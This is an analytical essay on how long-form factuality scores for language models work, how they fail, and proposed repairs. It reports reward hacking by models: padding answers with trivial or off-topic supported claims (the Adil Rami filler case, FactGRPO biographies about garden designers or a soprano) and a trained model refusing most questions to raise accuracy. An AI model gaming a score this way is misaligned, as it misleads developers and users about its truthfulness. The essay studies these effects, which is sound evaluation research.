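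The researchers also found six significant differences on two uncontroversial topics, quantum physics and the anime series *One Piece*, compared with 37 in the main test. This test had fewer topics and only two models, so the rates differ less than the counts. If the comparisons followed the same pattern as in the main test, there were 288 of them, and about 2% were significant, compared with about 6% in the main test.

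The precision result needs more caution, because Saeed and Razniewski define precision differently from FActScore. They divide the supported claims by the supported and refuted claims together and leave out the undecided ones:

precision = supported / (supported + refuted)

This formula can't measure the effect of omissions in Wikipedia. Suppose one persona writes 100 claims, of which Wikipedia supports 80, refutes 2 and leaves 18 undecided. Another persona writes 100 claims about people whom Wikipedia covers poorly, and Wikipedia supports 40, refutes 1 and leaves 59 undecided. Both have a precision of 97.6%, although Wikipedia supports twice as many of the first persona's claims. The personas' similar precision therefore doesn't show that Wikipedia covers their preferred facts equally well.

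A difference of 3.6 points could matter because precision in these tests was mostly well above 90%. Among the claims that Wikipedia could settle, a drop in precision from 98% to 94.4% would almost triple the share refuted, from 2% to 5.6%.

Still, the experiment supports the main point about framing, because the personas produced clearly different accounts of colonisation with similar precision figures. Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that their measures don't cover neutrality or omission and that an article can have high precision while being unbalanced.

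### Scoring Grokipedia against Wikipedia

Elon Musk launched Grokipedia in 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he had accused of left-wing bias. Saeed and Razniewski compared Grokipedia's articles with GPT-5-mini's on subjects whose Wikipedia articles are heavily edited, and the table gives the full verdicts.

| Verdict | GPT-5-mini, Wikipedia evidence | Grokipedia, Wikipedia evidence | GPT-5-mini, web evidence | Grokipedia, web evidence |
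|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 86.0% | 79.1% | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| Refuted | 0.8% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Undecided | 13.3% | 19.1% | 23.0% | 24.9% |

The support figures alone don't establish Saeed and Razniewski's conclusion that their encyclopedia is more factual than Grokipedia. Of the 6.9-point gap on Wikipedia evidence, about six points come from undecided claims and only one from refuted claims. Grokipedia may contain more invented details, or more true ones that Wikipedia lacks. Its articles averaged 7,376 words, compared with 2,016 for GPT-5-mini's, so they had more room for obscure details, true or invented.

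The refuted claims are better evidence. Wikipedia and the other websites each contradicted Grokipedia about twice as often as they contradicted GPT-5-mini, a gap of one percentage point in each case. If the gap came only from Wikipedia's slant, it should probably have narrowed when the evidence came from other websites, so the simplest explanation is that Grokipedia makes somewhat more factual mistakes. However, the other websites aren't fully independent of Wikipedia's slant, because the researchers selected the kinds of sources that Wikipedia's editors also tend to prefer, such as academic publishers and news agencies.

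Neither comparison can settle whether Grokipedia is less biased than Wikipedia. If Grokipedia had existed in 2009 and had described the chemical evidence from the Haymarket trial, a check against Wikipedia's sentence would have counted the description as an error, just as if Grokipedia had invented the chemists. The same check would have counted Wikipedia's mistaken sentence as correct if Grokipedia had copied it.

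Comparing the wording of two encyclopedias doesn't reveal slant either. Saeed and Razniewski compared the vocabulary of Grokipedia and of GPT-5-mini's articles with Wikipedia's, on a scale where 1 means the same words in the same proportions. Grokipedia scored higher, at 0.49 to 0.26, even though Wikipedia supported fewer of its claims. An editor could reverse the slant of a copied article by changing a few sentences about who was to blame, while barely changing the similarity score.

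## What happens when the score ranks or trains models

A developer can use a factuality score to choose which version of a model to release, or as a target in training. Both uses favour any change that raises the score, whether or not the answers become more truthful. Hibo Wardere's biography shows which changes would raise it. Wikipedia supports six of the biography's eight claims, and the other two are the true claim about her honour and the false date for her memoir. The last column uses K = 26, as before.

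| Change to the biography | Supported claims | Factual precision | F1@26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 8 | 75% | 35% |
| Correct the memoir's date | 7 of 8 | 88% | 41% |
| Replace the honour with another fact from her page | 7 of 8 | 88% | 41% |
| Leave out the honour | 6 of 7 | 86% | 36% |
| Keep only her birthplace | 1 of 1 | 100% | 7% |
| Add ten obvious claims, such as that Wardere is a person | 16 of 18 | 89% | 73% |

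Replacing a true fact with a better-documented one raises the score exactly as much as correcting a mistake. Cutting the biography to a single safe claim gives it perfect precision. F1@K penalizes that cut, but adding filler more than doubles the F1@K score, a larger gain than any other change in the table.

Adding a claim raises an answer's expected precision whenever the claim's chance of being judged supported is higher than the answer's current precision. Suppose the model gives an obscure claim a 95% chance of being true, and the scorer confirms only half of such claims when they are true. The claim then has about a 48% chance of passing, while a platitude almost always passes. Adding the obscure claim to the Wardere biography therefore lowers the expected score.

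A developer who compares ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to pick one that leaves out obscure facts or pads its answers, even if nobody is trying to game the score.

### Obvious facts about a footballer

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, tested the filler trick with biographies of Adil Rami, a French footballer. They first asked ChatGPT for an ordinary biography, which scored 81.5% for factual precision. They then asked for something obviously true and easy to verify about Rami, repeated in several paraphrases. ChatGPT answered that he is a professional football player, belongs to a football squad and plays in a football league, and this answer scored 100%.

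The trick works because the splitter usually handles one sentence at a time and doesn't detect when several claims are equivalent. As Jiang and colleagues point out, a biography of Joe Biden that said ten times that he is human would also get a perfect score.

In the Rami example, a person had to ask for the filler. Jiang and colleagues also report that models deliberately trained to write such text easily scored above 80% without conveying any substantial knowledge. This makes the weakness more serious, but a model trained only to score well might or might not learn to write filler.

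### How the score became a training signal

FactTune, an early method that *FactAlign* builds on, uses FActScore to rank a model's own answers in pairs. Training with direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the model more likely to write the higher-ranked answer and less likely to write the other. Suppose one answer makes eight true claims, of which Wikipedia supports six, and another makes seven true claims that Wikipedia supports and one false claim. FActScore ranks the second answer higher, so the training favours the answer with the false claim.

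FLAME (2024) applies the same idea to general requests. A classifier first identifies requests that call for facts. For these, the model trains on its own answers instead of human-written ones, because human text may contain facts the model never learned, and imitating it can teach the model to make things up. FLAME then ranks pairs of answers by factual precision. For other requests, it ranks them by how well they follow the instructions.

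*FactAlign* labels individual answers and sentences as good or bad examples. An answer is good if its F1@100 is above 75%, so even an answer whose claims are all supported needs at least 61 of them. A sentence is good only if Wikipedia supports every claim in it. *FactAlign* specifies that "supported" means supported by Wikipedia, not "globally true".

The sentence rule is harsh on true claims that Wikipedia lacks. If the scorer confirms 90% of true claims, independently of each other, then a sentence with four true claims becomes a bad example 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). For an obscure person, where the scorer might confirm only half, the figure is 94%. Training would then push the model away from nearly all of its detailed, accurate sentences about that person. (A reward that punished only refuted claims would avoid this, but it has costs of its own.)

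### A reward for any supported claim

FactGRPO scores new answers throughout training instead of preparing labelled examples in advance. The model reasons about a prompt and writes several answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Amatya and colleagues give the reward as

r = S/(1 + T) + λ₁ log(1 + S) + λ₂J

S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. J is 1 if a language model picks the answer over a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights for detail and relevance. In the released settings, λ₁ is 0 and λ₂ is 0.1, so relevance can add at most 0.1. An answer with badly formatted reasoning gets −1.

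The score is S/(1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The 1 avoids division by zero, but it also favours longer answers. At 50% precision, an answer with two claims scores 1/3, or 0.33, and an answer with twenty scores 10/21, or 0.48. Every additional supported claim raises the score, even if it is irrelevant to the question.

Amatya and colleagues published five biographies from their first FactGRPO run that show what the formula allows. In each one, the model wrote mostly about something better documented than the person.

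| Requested biography | What the answer mostly described | S/(1 + T) |
|---|---|---|
| Diego Suarez, garden designer | Garden designers in general | 0.93 |
| Shaolin, humorist | The Shaolin Temple in China | 0.84 |
| Alexandre Hohagen | The origins of his first name and surname | 0.75 |
| Kubota Beisen, artist | Japanese art of the period | 0.74 |
| Rangi Te Kanawa | Kiri Te Kanawa, a famous soprano | 0.67 |

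None of the five earned anything for relevance. If the model had known ten true facts about Suarez and the search results had supported five of them, its biography would have earned 5/11, or 0.45, plus at most 0.1. An admission that it knew nothing about him would have earned zero if the scorer found no claims in it. The answer about gardeners in general scored higher than either of these would have.

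That run had left out the relevance term, so it didn't fairly test the published reward. Amatya and colleagues repeated the training with the term included, and the reward still rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims. The relevance term contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

They describe this as reward hacking, meaning a model raises its reward without doing what the designers wanted. Their figures show that filler raises the reward, but not that training taught the model to write more of it. According to their relevance filter, the untrained model averaged 1.4 supported but irrelevant claims per biography, while the FactGRPO version averaged 1.1. On general fact-seeking requests, the average rose from 4.0 to 4.4. The filter also removes some relevant claims, so differences this small mean little.

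### Five methods, rebuilt

Before 2026, nobody had independently reproduced the published gains for these methods. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt FLAME, FactAlign and FactGRPO, along with KnowRL and FAITH, two methods designed mainly for short answers. They first followed each paper's set-up as closely as they could.

| Method and measure | Published result | Rebuilt result |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME: lead over standard training on biographies | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
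| *FactAlign*: change in F1@100 after training | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| FactGRPO: precision on biographies | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| KnowRL: accuracy on the short questions it answers | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
| FAITH: average precision gain | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

None of the five reproduced in full, though differences in training can explain some of the failures. The rebuilt *FactAlign* was trained without the general data that the original mixed in, and the original paper also found a small loss without that data. The released *FactAlign* model, however, made 19% fewer unsupported claims per answer than the model it started from, and 6% more supported ones. The FactGRPO run had only 400 training steps, about 11% of the published number.

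KnowRL's result, which is for the model its developers released, shows how a score can improve because a model answers fewer questions. The accuracy figure leaves out refusals, as FActScore does. After training, the model refused 93% of questions, up from 10%, and the number it answered correctly fell from nine to two out of 500.

KnowRL's reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, answering scores 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. This reward may suit a developer who wants a cautious model.

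### The same model and the same test

Amatya and colleagues then used each of the five methods to train a version of one open model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and gave every version the same tests. VeriScore checked answers to 490 biography prompts and 248 general requests. The models also answered short questions, including 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

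| Version | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Precision | F1@20, relevant claims only | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 32.5 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 32.4 | 42.4% |
| *FactAlign* | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 32.6 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 29.1 | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 34.2 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 3.6 | 17.0% |

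No method was substantially better than the untrained model, though FactGRPO had looked more precise on biographies when Wikipedia was the source. FAITH has the highest precision because its biographies average only three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. They are probably this short because FAITH was trained on short answers to quiz-like questions.

On the general requests, FAITH's precision was 10.1% when answers without claims counted as zero and 78.1% when they were left out. This 68-point difference is far larger than the improvement from any of the training methods.

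FactGRPO's gain of 1.7 points in the relevant-only F1 is statistically significant at K = 20 but not at K = 23. The gain may not come from the reward. FactGRPO first trains the model to imitate example answers, then trains it with the reward. The model scored 39.4 on ordinary F1@20 after imitation alone and 38.3 after reward training.

The other methods show the same pattern. Wherever the researchers could compare a version before and after the final training stage, its long-answer scores changed by less than three points, and none of the changes was significant. The researchers suggest that the earlier imitation stage had already fixed the length and format of the answers.

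The reward formulas also rank the models differently. When Amatya and colleagues scored the long answers with FLAME's reward, the untrained model's answers scored higher than FLAME's. FactGRPO's reward gave the highest scores to the FactGRPO model's answers, but only because every other version failed the reward's formatting check.

These results are good evidence against assuming that published gains will carry over to another model, but much weaker evidence that the methods can't work. Most training budgets were smaller than the originals, and the researchers adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They trained each method only once, so they can't tell how much the results vary between runs. A full-length FactGRPO run might produce the published gain, much more filler, or both.

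### Training on what the model "believes"

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* compared Wikipedia text with a model's own answers as training data for reducing made-up claims. Before training, one of two filters removed doubtful claims from the answers. The first kept claims that Wikipedia supported. The second used a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is correct. The paper treats the probe's predictions as the model's beliefs.

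The researchers trained three older open models with about seven billion parameters each, then asked them for biographies of other people. The table shows the share of claims that Wikipedia supported.

| Training text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 29.6% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| Openings of Wikipedia pages | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| The model's own answers, with claims kept at random | 53.4% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
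| The model's own answers, with claims that Wikipedia supported | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| The model's own answers, with claims that the probe accepted | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

Training on text filtered with the probe gave the best results, although Wikipedia supported fewer of the claims in that text than in the text filtered with Wikipedia. The probe also did better on medical terms and plots, but its lead on Llama 2's plot summaries was only 0.1 points. The paper's explanation is that a model trained on unfamiliar facts learns to make claims beyond its knowledge. Consistent with this, the probe's advantage was generally largest for subjects that appear least often in a large collection of training text.

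Calling the probe's verdicts "beliefs" is a stretch, because the probe was trained on labels based on Wikipedia. It learned to recognise the kind of claim that Wikipedia tends to support, and the same kind of claim scored well in the final test. When the two filters disagreed, the claims that only the probe accepted were usually shorter and less detailed. Some of the gain could come from teaching the model to choose safe, well-documented facts. Checking the model's claims by web search, or having people with full internet access check them, would help separate this effect from a real fall in errors.

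Much of the improvement also came with shorter answers. Training with the probe cut Mistral's answers from 63 claims to about 11 and raised refusals from 1% to 29%. Multiplying the average number of claims by the share supported gives about 19 supported facts per biography before training and 8 after, even without counting the refusals. Keeping claims at random raised Mistral's score by 24 points, about half of the 47-point gain. The researchers kept the amount of training text equal across the filters, so length doesn't explain the probe's lead over the Wikipedia filter.

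Training on one kind of subject also helped on others. A version of Mistral trained on its own plot summaries, filtered by the probe, reached 68.6% on biographies, though it refused 44.5% of them. It probably learned to keep its answers short and to decline when unsure, since plot summaries can't have taught it many new facts about those people.

### The error rates that OpenAI publishes

Developers report some factuality scores in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards at release. *HalluHard* cites OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) for an error rate of around 1% on LongFact for the GPT-5 family without web access. The card also covers prompts from FActScore.

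The rates below are for GPT-5's reasoning version and for o3, the model it replaced. The first two rows come from OpenAI's chart for models without web access, and the last two from its chart for models that could search the web.

| Model | Web access | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | no | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| o3 | no | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
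| GPT-5 | yes | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| o3 | yes | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |

The figure of about 1% is accurate for LongFact, but the rate without web access was roughly three times as high on biographies. OpenAI kept FActScore's prompts but replaced its scorer, so these numbers aren't comparable with Min and colleagues' scores.

In OpenAI's version, o3 lists the claims in an answer and then checks them in groups of ten. It can make up to three web searches per claim. It labels each claim true, false or unsure.

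The published instructions require o3 to list a repeated claim only once and leave out irrelevant ones, which should stop the simplest version of the Adil Rami trick from working. But the relevance rule is loose. A claim counts if its subject appears in the prompt or is related to something in it. A prompt for a biography of "Diego Suarez (garden designer)" mentions garden designers, so general facts about garden designers could still count.

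Neither the section on hallucinations nor the published instructions explain how claims labeled "unsure" affect the error rate. If a grader labels 1 claim in 100 false and 10 unsure, the error rate is 1% when only false claims count as errors and 11% when unsure ones count too.

OpenAI's error rates per claim seem more likely to count only false claims than to include those marked "unsure". Under the instructions, o3 must explain how the evidence contradicts a claim it marks as false, and it may use "unsure" only when the evidence is inconclusive. However, OpenAI writes that it follows FActScore and LongFact in reporting error rates per claim, and FActScore penalises every claim without support, so "unsure" might also count as an error.

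If a score counts only false claims, a rate near 1% does not show that the rest are true. When Saeed and Razniewski checked a sample of GPT-5-mini's claims against Wikipedia, they also found only about 1% refuted, but nearly a third were undecided. The undecided share in OpenAI's test was probably much lower, because its grader can search the web and its questions mostly concern better-known subjects. OpenAI would need to publish that share to confirm this.

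The card also reports results on prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, where another grader with web access looked for errors. GPT-5's reasoning version had an error rate 65% below o3's. Human checkers agreed with the grader on 75% of its claims. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find real errors that the people had missed. That is plausible, but the 75% figure applies to this grader, not to o3's grading on the public prompts.

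Later OpenAI documents use different tests. The October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 card reports hallucinations only on SimpleQA's short questions. For GPT-5.5, released in 2026, OpenAI used conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's. According to the newsletter writer karozieminski, the chance of any mistake in a whole answer fell by only 3%, because the new model makes more claims.

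If 3% of claims are wrong, independently of each other, an answer with 20 claims has a 46% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.97²⁰). If the error rate falls to 2.3% but the answer grows to 26 claims, the chance is 45%. Factual precision would clearly improve, but a reader who needs the whole answer to be right would hardly notice a difference.

OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts, Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*. This relative figure doesn't show how often either model is wrong. A drop in the error rate from 2% to 1% would give almost the same figure as a drop from 40% to 19%.

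The choice of questions can matter even more than the grader. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's reasoning version, even with web search, hallucinated about 30% of its claims on HalluHard. HalluHard's rule is stricter, since a claim also fails if its citation is wrong, and its questions call for specialist detail. Fan and colleagues argue that LongFact has become too easy because its topics are well documented. A developer who ranks new models on LongFact alone would now be comparing models that differ by a fraction of a point, on the subjects where reference sources are most complete.

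## Ways to repair the score, and what each costs

Researchers have proposed repairs to almost every step of the calculation, from the labels to the people who check them. Most of them help, but each has a drawback. The easiest repair changes only the arithmetic, not the software.

### Keeping undecided claims separate

A scorer that labels claims as supported, refuted or undecided can report the share of each. Saeed and Razniewski do this for the articles in LLMpedia. They also report their version of precision, which is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims that were either supported or refuted.

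On the random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles, precision is 97.1% and the supported share is 68.4%. (Saeed and Razniewski call the supported share the "true rate", which again conflates support with truth.) Both figures are averages over articles. An article with one supported claim, one refuted claim and eight undecided ones has a precision of 50%, and it counts as much as an article with ten supported claims. If all of an article's claims are undecided, its precision is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

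Precision excludes claims that no source mentions, so a model trained to raise it could add such claims freely, even if it made them up. Suppose an answer makes six supported claims and the model adds four inventions that no source mentions. Precision stays at 100%, while the supported share drops to 60%.

But the numbers would be the same if the four extra claims were true but missing from the source. Saeed and Razniewski give the LLMpedia article on the computational linguistics conference a precision of 100%, although its supported share is 40%. Other websites supported most of its undecided claims, so the supported share was more misleading than the precision in this case.

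Publishing the shares of supported, refuted and undecided claims avoids choosing between the formulas, but it gives up the single ranking that most people want from a score. If one model has 70% supported and 5% refuted claims, and another has 60% and 1%, which model is more factual depends on how many of their undecided claims are true.

A compromise is to count undecided claims as partly wrong. Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, collected 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots and built a scorer called VERIFY, which searches the web and uses three labels. Their hallucination score, where lower is better, is

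H = (n_r + 0.5n_u)/√N

where n_r is the number of refuted claims, n_u the number of undecided ones and N the total.

Of the eight claims in the Wardere biography, one is refuted and one is undecided, so H = 1.5/√8, or 0.53. The square root makes long answers look worse. An answer with 16 claims and the same proportions would get 0.75.

The weight of 0.5 came from a manual analysis and is reasonable if about half the undecided claims are false. But no fixed weight can suit every model. In the earlier example of two invented models, 82% of one model's rejected claims were true, compared with 13% of the other's.

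How a scorer treats missing evidence can change its results substantially. The table shows factual precision on FactBench's hardest prompts, with undecided claims counted as failures.

| Scorer | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 57.1% | 55.5% | 57.3% | 56.8% |
| SAFE | 67.4% | 64.7% | 65.8% | 64.8% |
| VERIFY | 75.7% | 73.8% | 70.1% | 68.6% |
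| Factcheck-GPT | 87.4% | 84.1% | 82.8% | 83.8% |

When Factcheck-GPT finds no evidence about a claim, it relies on what the verifier model learned in training, whereas VERIFY labels the claim undecidable. The larger Llama model scores higher than the smaller one under Factcheck-GPT but lower under VERIFY. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that the larger model had fewer refuted claims but the most undecidable ones, mainly because it used more subjective words such as "solid" and "well-known". The scorers also split answers into claims differently, so their treatment of missing evidence doesn't fully explain the difference in scores.

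VERIFY's verdicts correlated better with human judgments than the other scorers' did. However, the annotators had only two labels, Factual and Other, and Other covered both refuted and undecided claims. The test therefore doesn't measure whether VERIFY correctly separates refuted claims from undecided ones, which is the purpose of the third label.

### Adding more sources

Using sources beyond Wikipedia directly addresses the coverage gap. BAFE, which checks Wikipedia before running one Google search, agreed best with annotators who could use the whole internet. Zhao and colleagues give an example of why this helps. FActScore rejects the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* when it appears in a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, because Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't name the director.

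A claim passes BAFE if either source supports it. If the two checks were independent, with chances t₁ and t₂ of passing a true claim, the combined chance would be

t = 1 − (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂)

If the first check passes 50% of true claims (t₁) and the second passes 70% (t₂), the pair passes 85% (t). By the same formula, if each check passes 5% of false claims, the pair passes nearly 10%. Real sources overlap, so both increases are smaller in practice. BAFE also never searches for evidence against a claim that Wikipedia supports, so a hoax on the page would pass at the first step. If neither source supports a claim, BAFE still counts it as a factual error, so it keeps the closed-world assumption but applies it to a larger source.

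Zhao and colleagues used BAFE to study how the length of GPT-4o's biographies affects their factual precision, which fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. After testing other explanations, they concluded that the model runs out of facts it can recall reliably and turns to less certain ones. This is plausible, but a longer biography also contains more obscure details, which any source is less likely to cover. If 96% of the claims were true at both lengths, a fall from 98% to 94% in t, the share of true claims scored as supported, would produce about the same decline.

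Saeed and Razniewski widened their source more selectively. Their set of other websites consists of 133 domains, each with a quality score, and excludes Wikipedia and its copies. This keeps out most of the machine-written sites that an open search would return, but it might not have kept out the toaster hoax, which a Scottish government website had repeated.

Restricting evidence to a list of domains reduces coverage. The list yielded no usable evidence for 28.2% of the subjects absent from Wikipedia. A newspaper like the Waltham Forest Echo, which covered Wardere's honour, is unlikely to make a list of 133 domains for the whole world. Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that Wikipedia leans towards Western subjects and men, but their list favours .gov addresses, which belong to American government bodies, and .edu addresses, which belong almost entirely to American colleges. Whoever selects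 the domains decides whose facts can be supported, so the list and the reasons for it should be public, as Saeed and Razniewski's is.

Web evidence also changes between runs. In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) released a test of 1,096 prompts with the complete web pages their searches had found. Like the saved searches in *SciHazard*, these pages may not cover the claims a new model makes.

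Liu and colleagues also replaced the arbitrary K in F1@K with a list of facts that a good answer should cover. For each prompt without human answers, they collected answers from four language models and kept every claim that their scorer judged supported, about 71 per prompt. This measures recall much better than a fixed K. But a true fact that the search failed to confirm is left off the list, so the coverage gap now affects recall as well as precision. The four models also have an advantage if they are scored against this list.

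Some true claims fail because they were extracted incompletely, which adding sources cannot fix. Liu and colleagues checked 451 claims that SAFE had extracted and found that 12.7% were incomplete. One answer stated that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but SAFE left out the condition. Their method uses three language models to find incomplete claims and then repairs them. It left 19% fewer incomplete claims than the best alternative, but it requires several more model calls per claim.

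### Rewarding answers that nothing contradicts

Training raises the stakes, because a reward that treats undecided claims as failures teaches a model to drop true details. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tried a reward that punishes only contradictions. An answer gets 1 if the verifier finds no conflict between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds even one. The procedure is:

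1. Take prompts from real chatbot conversations that call for checkable facts.
2. Search Google with a reference answer to each prompt and save up to ten pages. Discard the prompt if fewer than three pages turn up.
3. During training, pick the eight saved passages that best match the model's new answer.
4. Have a larger model read the passages and the whole answer together and look for contradictions.

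Training also penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. The last column gives scores on a test of general helpfulness in which a language model compares answers.

| Training | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | Helpfulness (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
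| DPO on pairs ranked by VeriScore | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| VeriScore as the reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Contradiction-only reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of supported claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model dropped were unsupported. This is much better than the result of the probe-filtered training described earlier, in which Mistral lost more than half its supported facts.

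A reward that ignores undecided claims still reduces their number, probably because any doubtful claim might be contradicted, and one contradiction loses the whole reward. Dropping the most doubtful claims is the easiest way to improve the odds of keeping it. If each claim has a 5% chance of being contradicted, an answer with 30 claims keeps its reward 21% of the time (0.95³⁰), and one with 14 claims keeps it 49% of the time.

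The same arithmetic favours an answer with no claims, which always earns 1. When the penalty for drifting was too weak, the model wrote answers too short to be useful. Refusing a short question also never earns less than answering it, because a refusal and a correct answer get the same reward, so only the drift penalty keeps the model answering. After training, the model declined 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set about entities of varying popularity. It was right on 40% of those it answered, up from 22%.

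The all-or-nothing rule also matters, because when Chen, Asai and colleagues instead rewarded the model for the share of its claims that nothing contradicted, it learned to add correct but less relevant statements.

The reward does little against inventions on subjects that the documents barely cover. If the saved pages contradict only 5% of such inventions, the other 95% go unpunished. Step 2 also removes prompts with little web evidence, so training included few subjects where missing evidence is the main problem. Still, the gains carried over to FActScore's biographies, which include little-known people. The unsupported share across those biographies fell from 76% to 46%. The method wasn't among the five that Amatya and colleagues rebuilt, but their results are a good reason to wait for an independent test.

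### Human-checked questions

People can check the questions as well as the answers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FACTORY*, found that automatically written tests contained questions that no model could answer well. One LongFact question is about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494, before the United States existed. Among FactBench's hard prompts, 16% contain words such as "best" or "top" that suggest a request for an opinion. Answers to such questions tend to receive undecided verdicts and lower the score without measuring a model's knowledge.

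For FACTORY, language models wrote questions about subjects from Wikipedia, and 39 annotators edited or rejected the bad questions. Each question had to be clear, factual and answerable from public sources, and its answer had to stay the same over time. This left 10,156 prompts, of which 421 form a hard set. Annotators then used search engines to check sentences from six models with access to retrieved passages. They found support for about 90% of claims on LongFact and about 60% on FACTORY's hard set.

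Chen, Li and colleagues describe the remaining 40% as "not factual", although elsewhere they define these more carefully as claims for which people couldn't find support online. The difference matters because they selected prompts for low scores. They kept a question only if Llama models scored below 60% on it with VeriScore, and the hard set contains questions on which Claude and GPT models scored around 50%. A question can produce a low score because models invent answers to it or because the source lacks the true ones, so this selection collects both kinds of question.

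The annotators' searches should have kept some true claims from counting against the models, but each sentence took about 12 minutes to check. At that rate, checking 100 sentences from each of six models takes 120 hours.

### Experts who revise their labels

One way to repair the score on specialist topics is to hire experts. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such experts are by having PhD-level specialists check claims in long AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among the rest. Most of these were sentences from the reports to which they had added an error.

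The experts judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. The published test set has 143 such claims, 120 with planted errors and 23 without, so an expert who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. If the accuracy figure refers to these claims, the experts misjudged 56, including at least 33 with planted errors. Most of their mistakes therefore came from accepting false claims, at least on a set where most claims were false.

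Huang and colleagues therefore let labels change. When a program's verdict differs from the label, an expert compares the program's evidence with the argument for the existing label, then keeps or changes the label depending on which is stronger. The program is scored only after this review. After three rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%.

In the first round, experts corrected 22.4% of the hidden claims after seeing a program's correct verdict, and a wrong verdict misled them on 2.8%. On another 11.2%, the expert and the program were both wrong, and the experts corrected none of these. A dispute begins only when the program's verdict differs from the expert's label, so mistakes they share tend to remain. If both read the same mistaken web pages, more rounds may not help.

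Checking the 944 claims took more than 400 expert-hours, or at least 25 minutes per claim. About two thirds of the effort on the test set went into the experts' initial labelling, because the three rounds of revision covered only disagreements. Revisable labels also make scores harder to compare, since a result is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the labels it used. Huang and colleagues warn that repeated revisions could bias the labels toward the outputs of the programs that propose the changes. They plan a new expert check whenever 5% of the verdicts have changed.

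The paper's own program, DeepFact-Eval, reached 83.4% accuracy on the finished labels, against 55.9% for SAFE and 52.5% for VeriScore. But versions of DeepFact-Eval had proposed revisions to those labels in two of the three rounds, so the labels may favor it. This probably doesn't explain the entire gap of more than 27 points, especially as SAFE and VeriScore read only snippets.

Older datasets have label errors too. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the labels. After the disagreements were audited, its estimated accuracy rose to 94.7%. Such an audit can raise this figure but not lower it, because nobody rechecks the labels that DeepFact-Eval agreed with.

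### Correcting the score from a checked sample

Human labels are too expensive for every claim, but a modest number can correct an automatic score. Solving the earlier formula for the measured score, M = pt + (1 − p)f, for the true share gives

p = (M − f)/(t − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Applied to the two invented models from earlier, it recovers the right ranking:

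- **Model A:** (0.452 − 0.02)/(0.50 − 0.02) = 90%
- **Model B:** (0.7175 − 0.02)/(0.95 − 0.02) = 75%

The correction fails if t is measured on the wrong kind of claim. Someone who measured t as 95% on model B's famous subjects and used the same value for model A's obscure ones would raise model A's score from 45% to 46%, and model B would still appear far ahead.

SAFE, for example, accepted 40.6% of the DeepFact claims that the experts' final labels counted as supported. The published accuracy figures imply that it also accepted about 20% of the other claims and would have scored the whole set at about 33%. The correction raises that score to (0.326 − 0.199)/(0.406 − 0.199), or 61%, which matches the share the experts labeled as supported because t and f came from the same claims. Correcting a biography score of 75% with these rates would give 266%.

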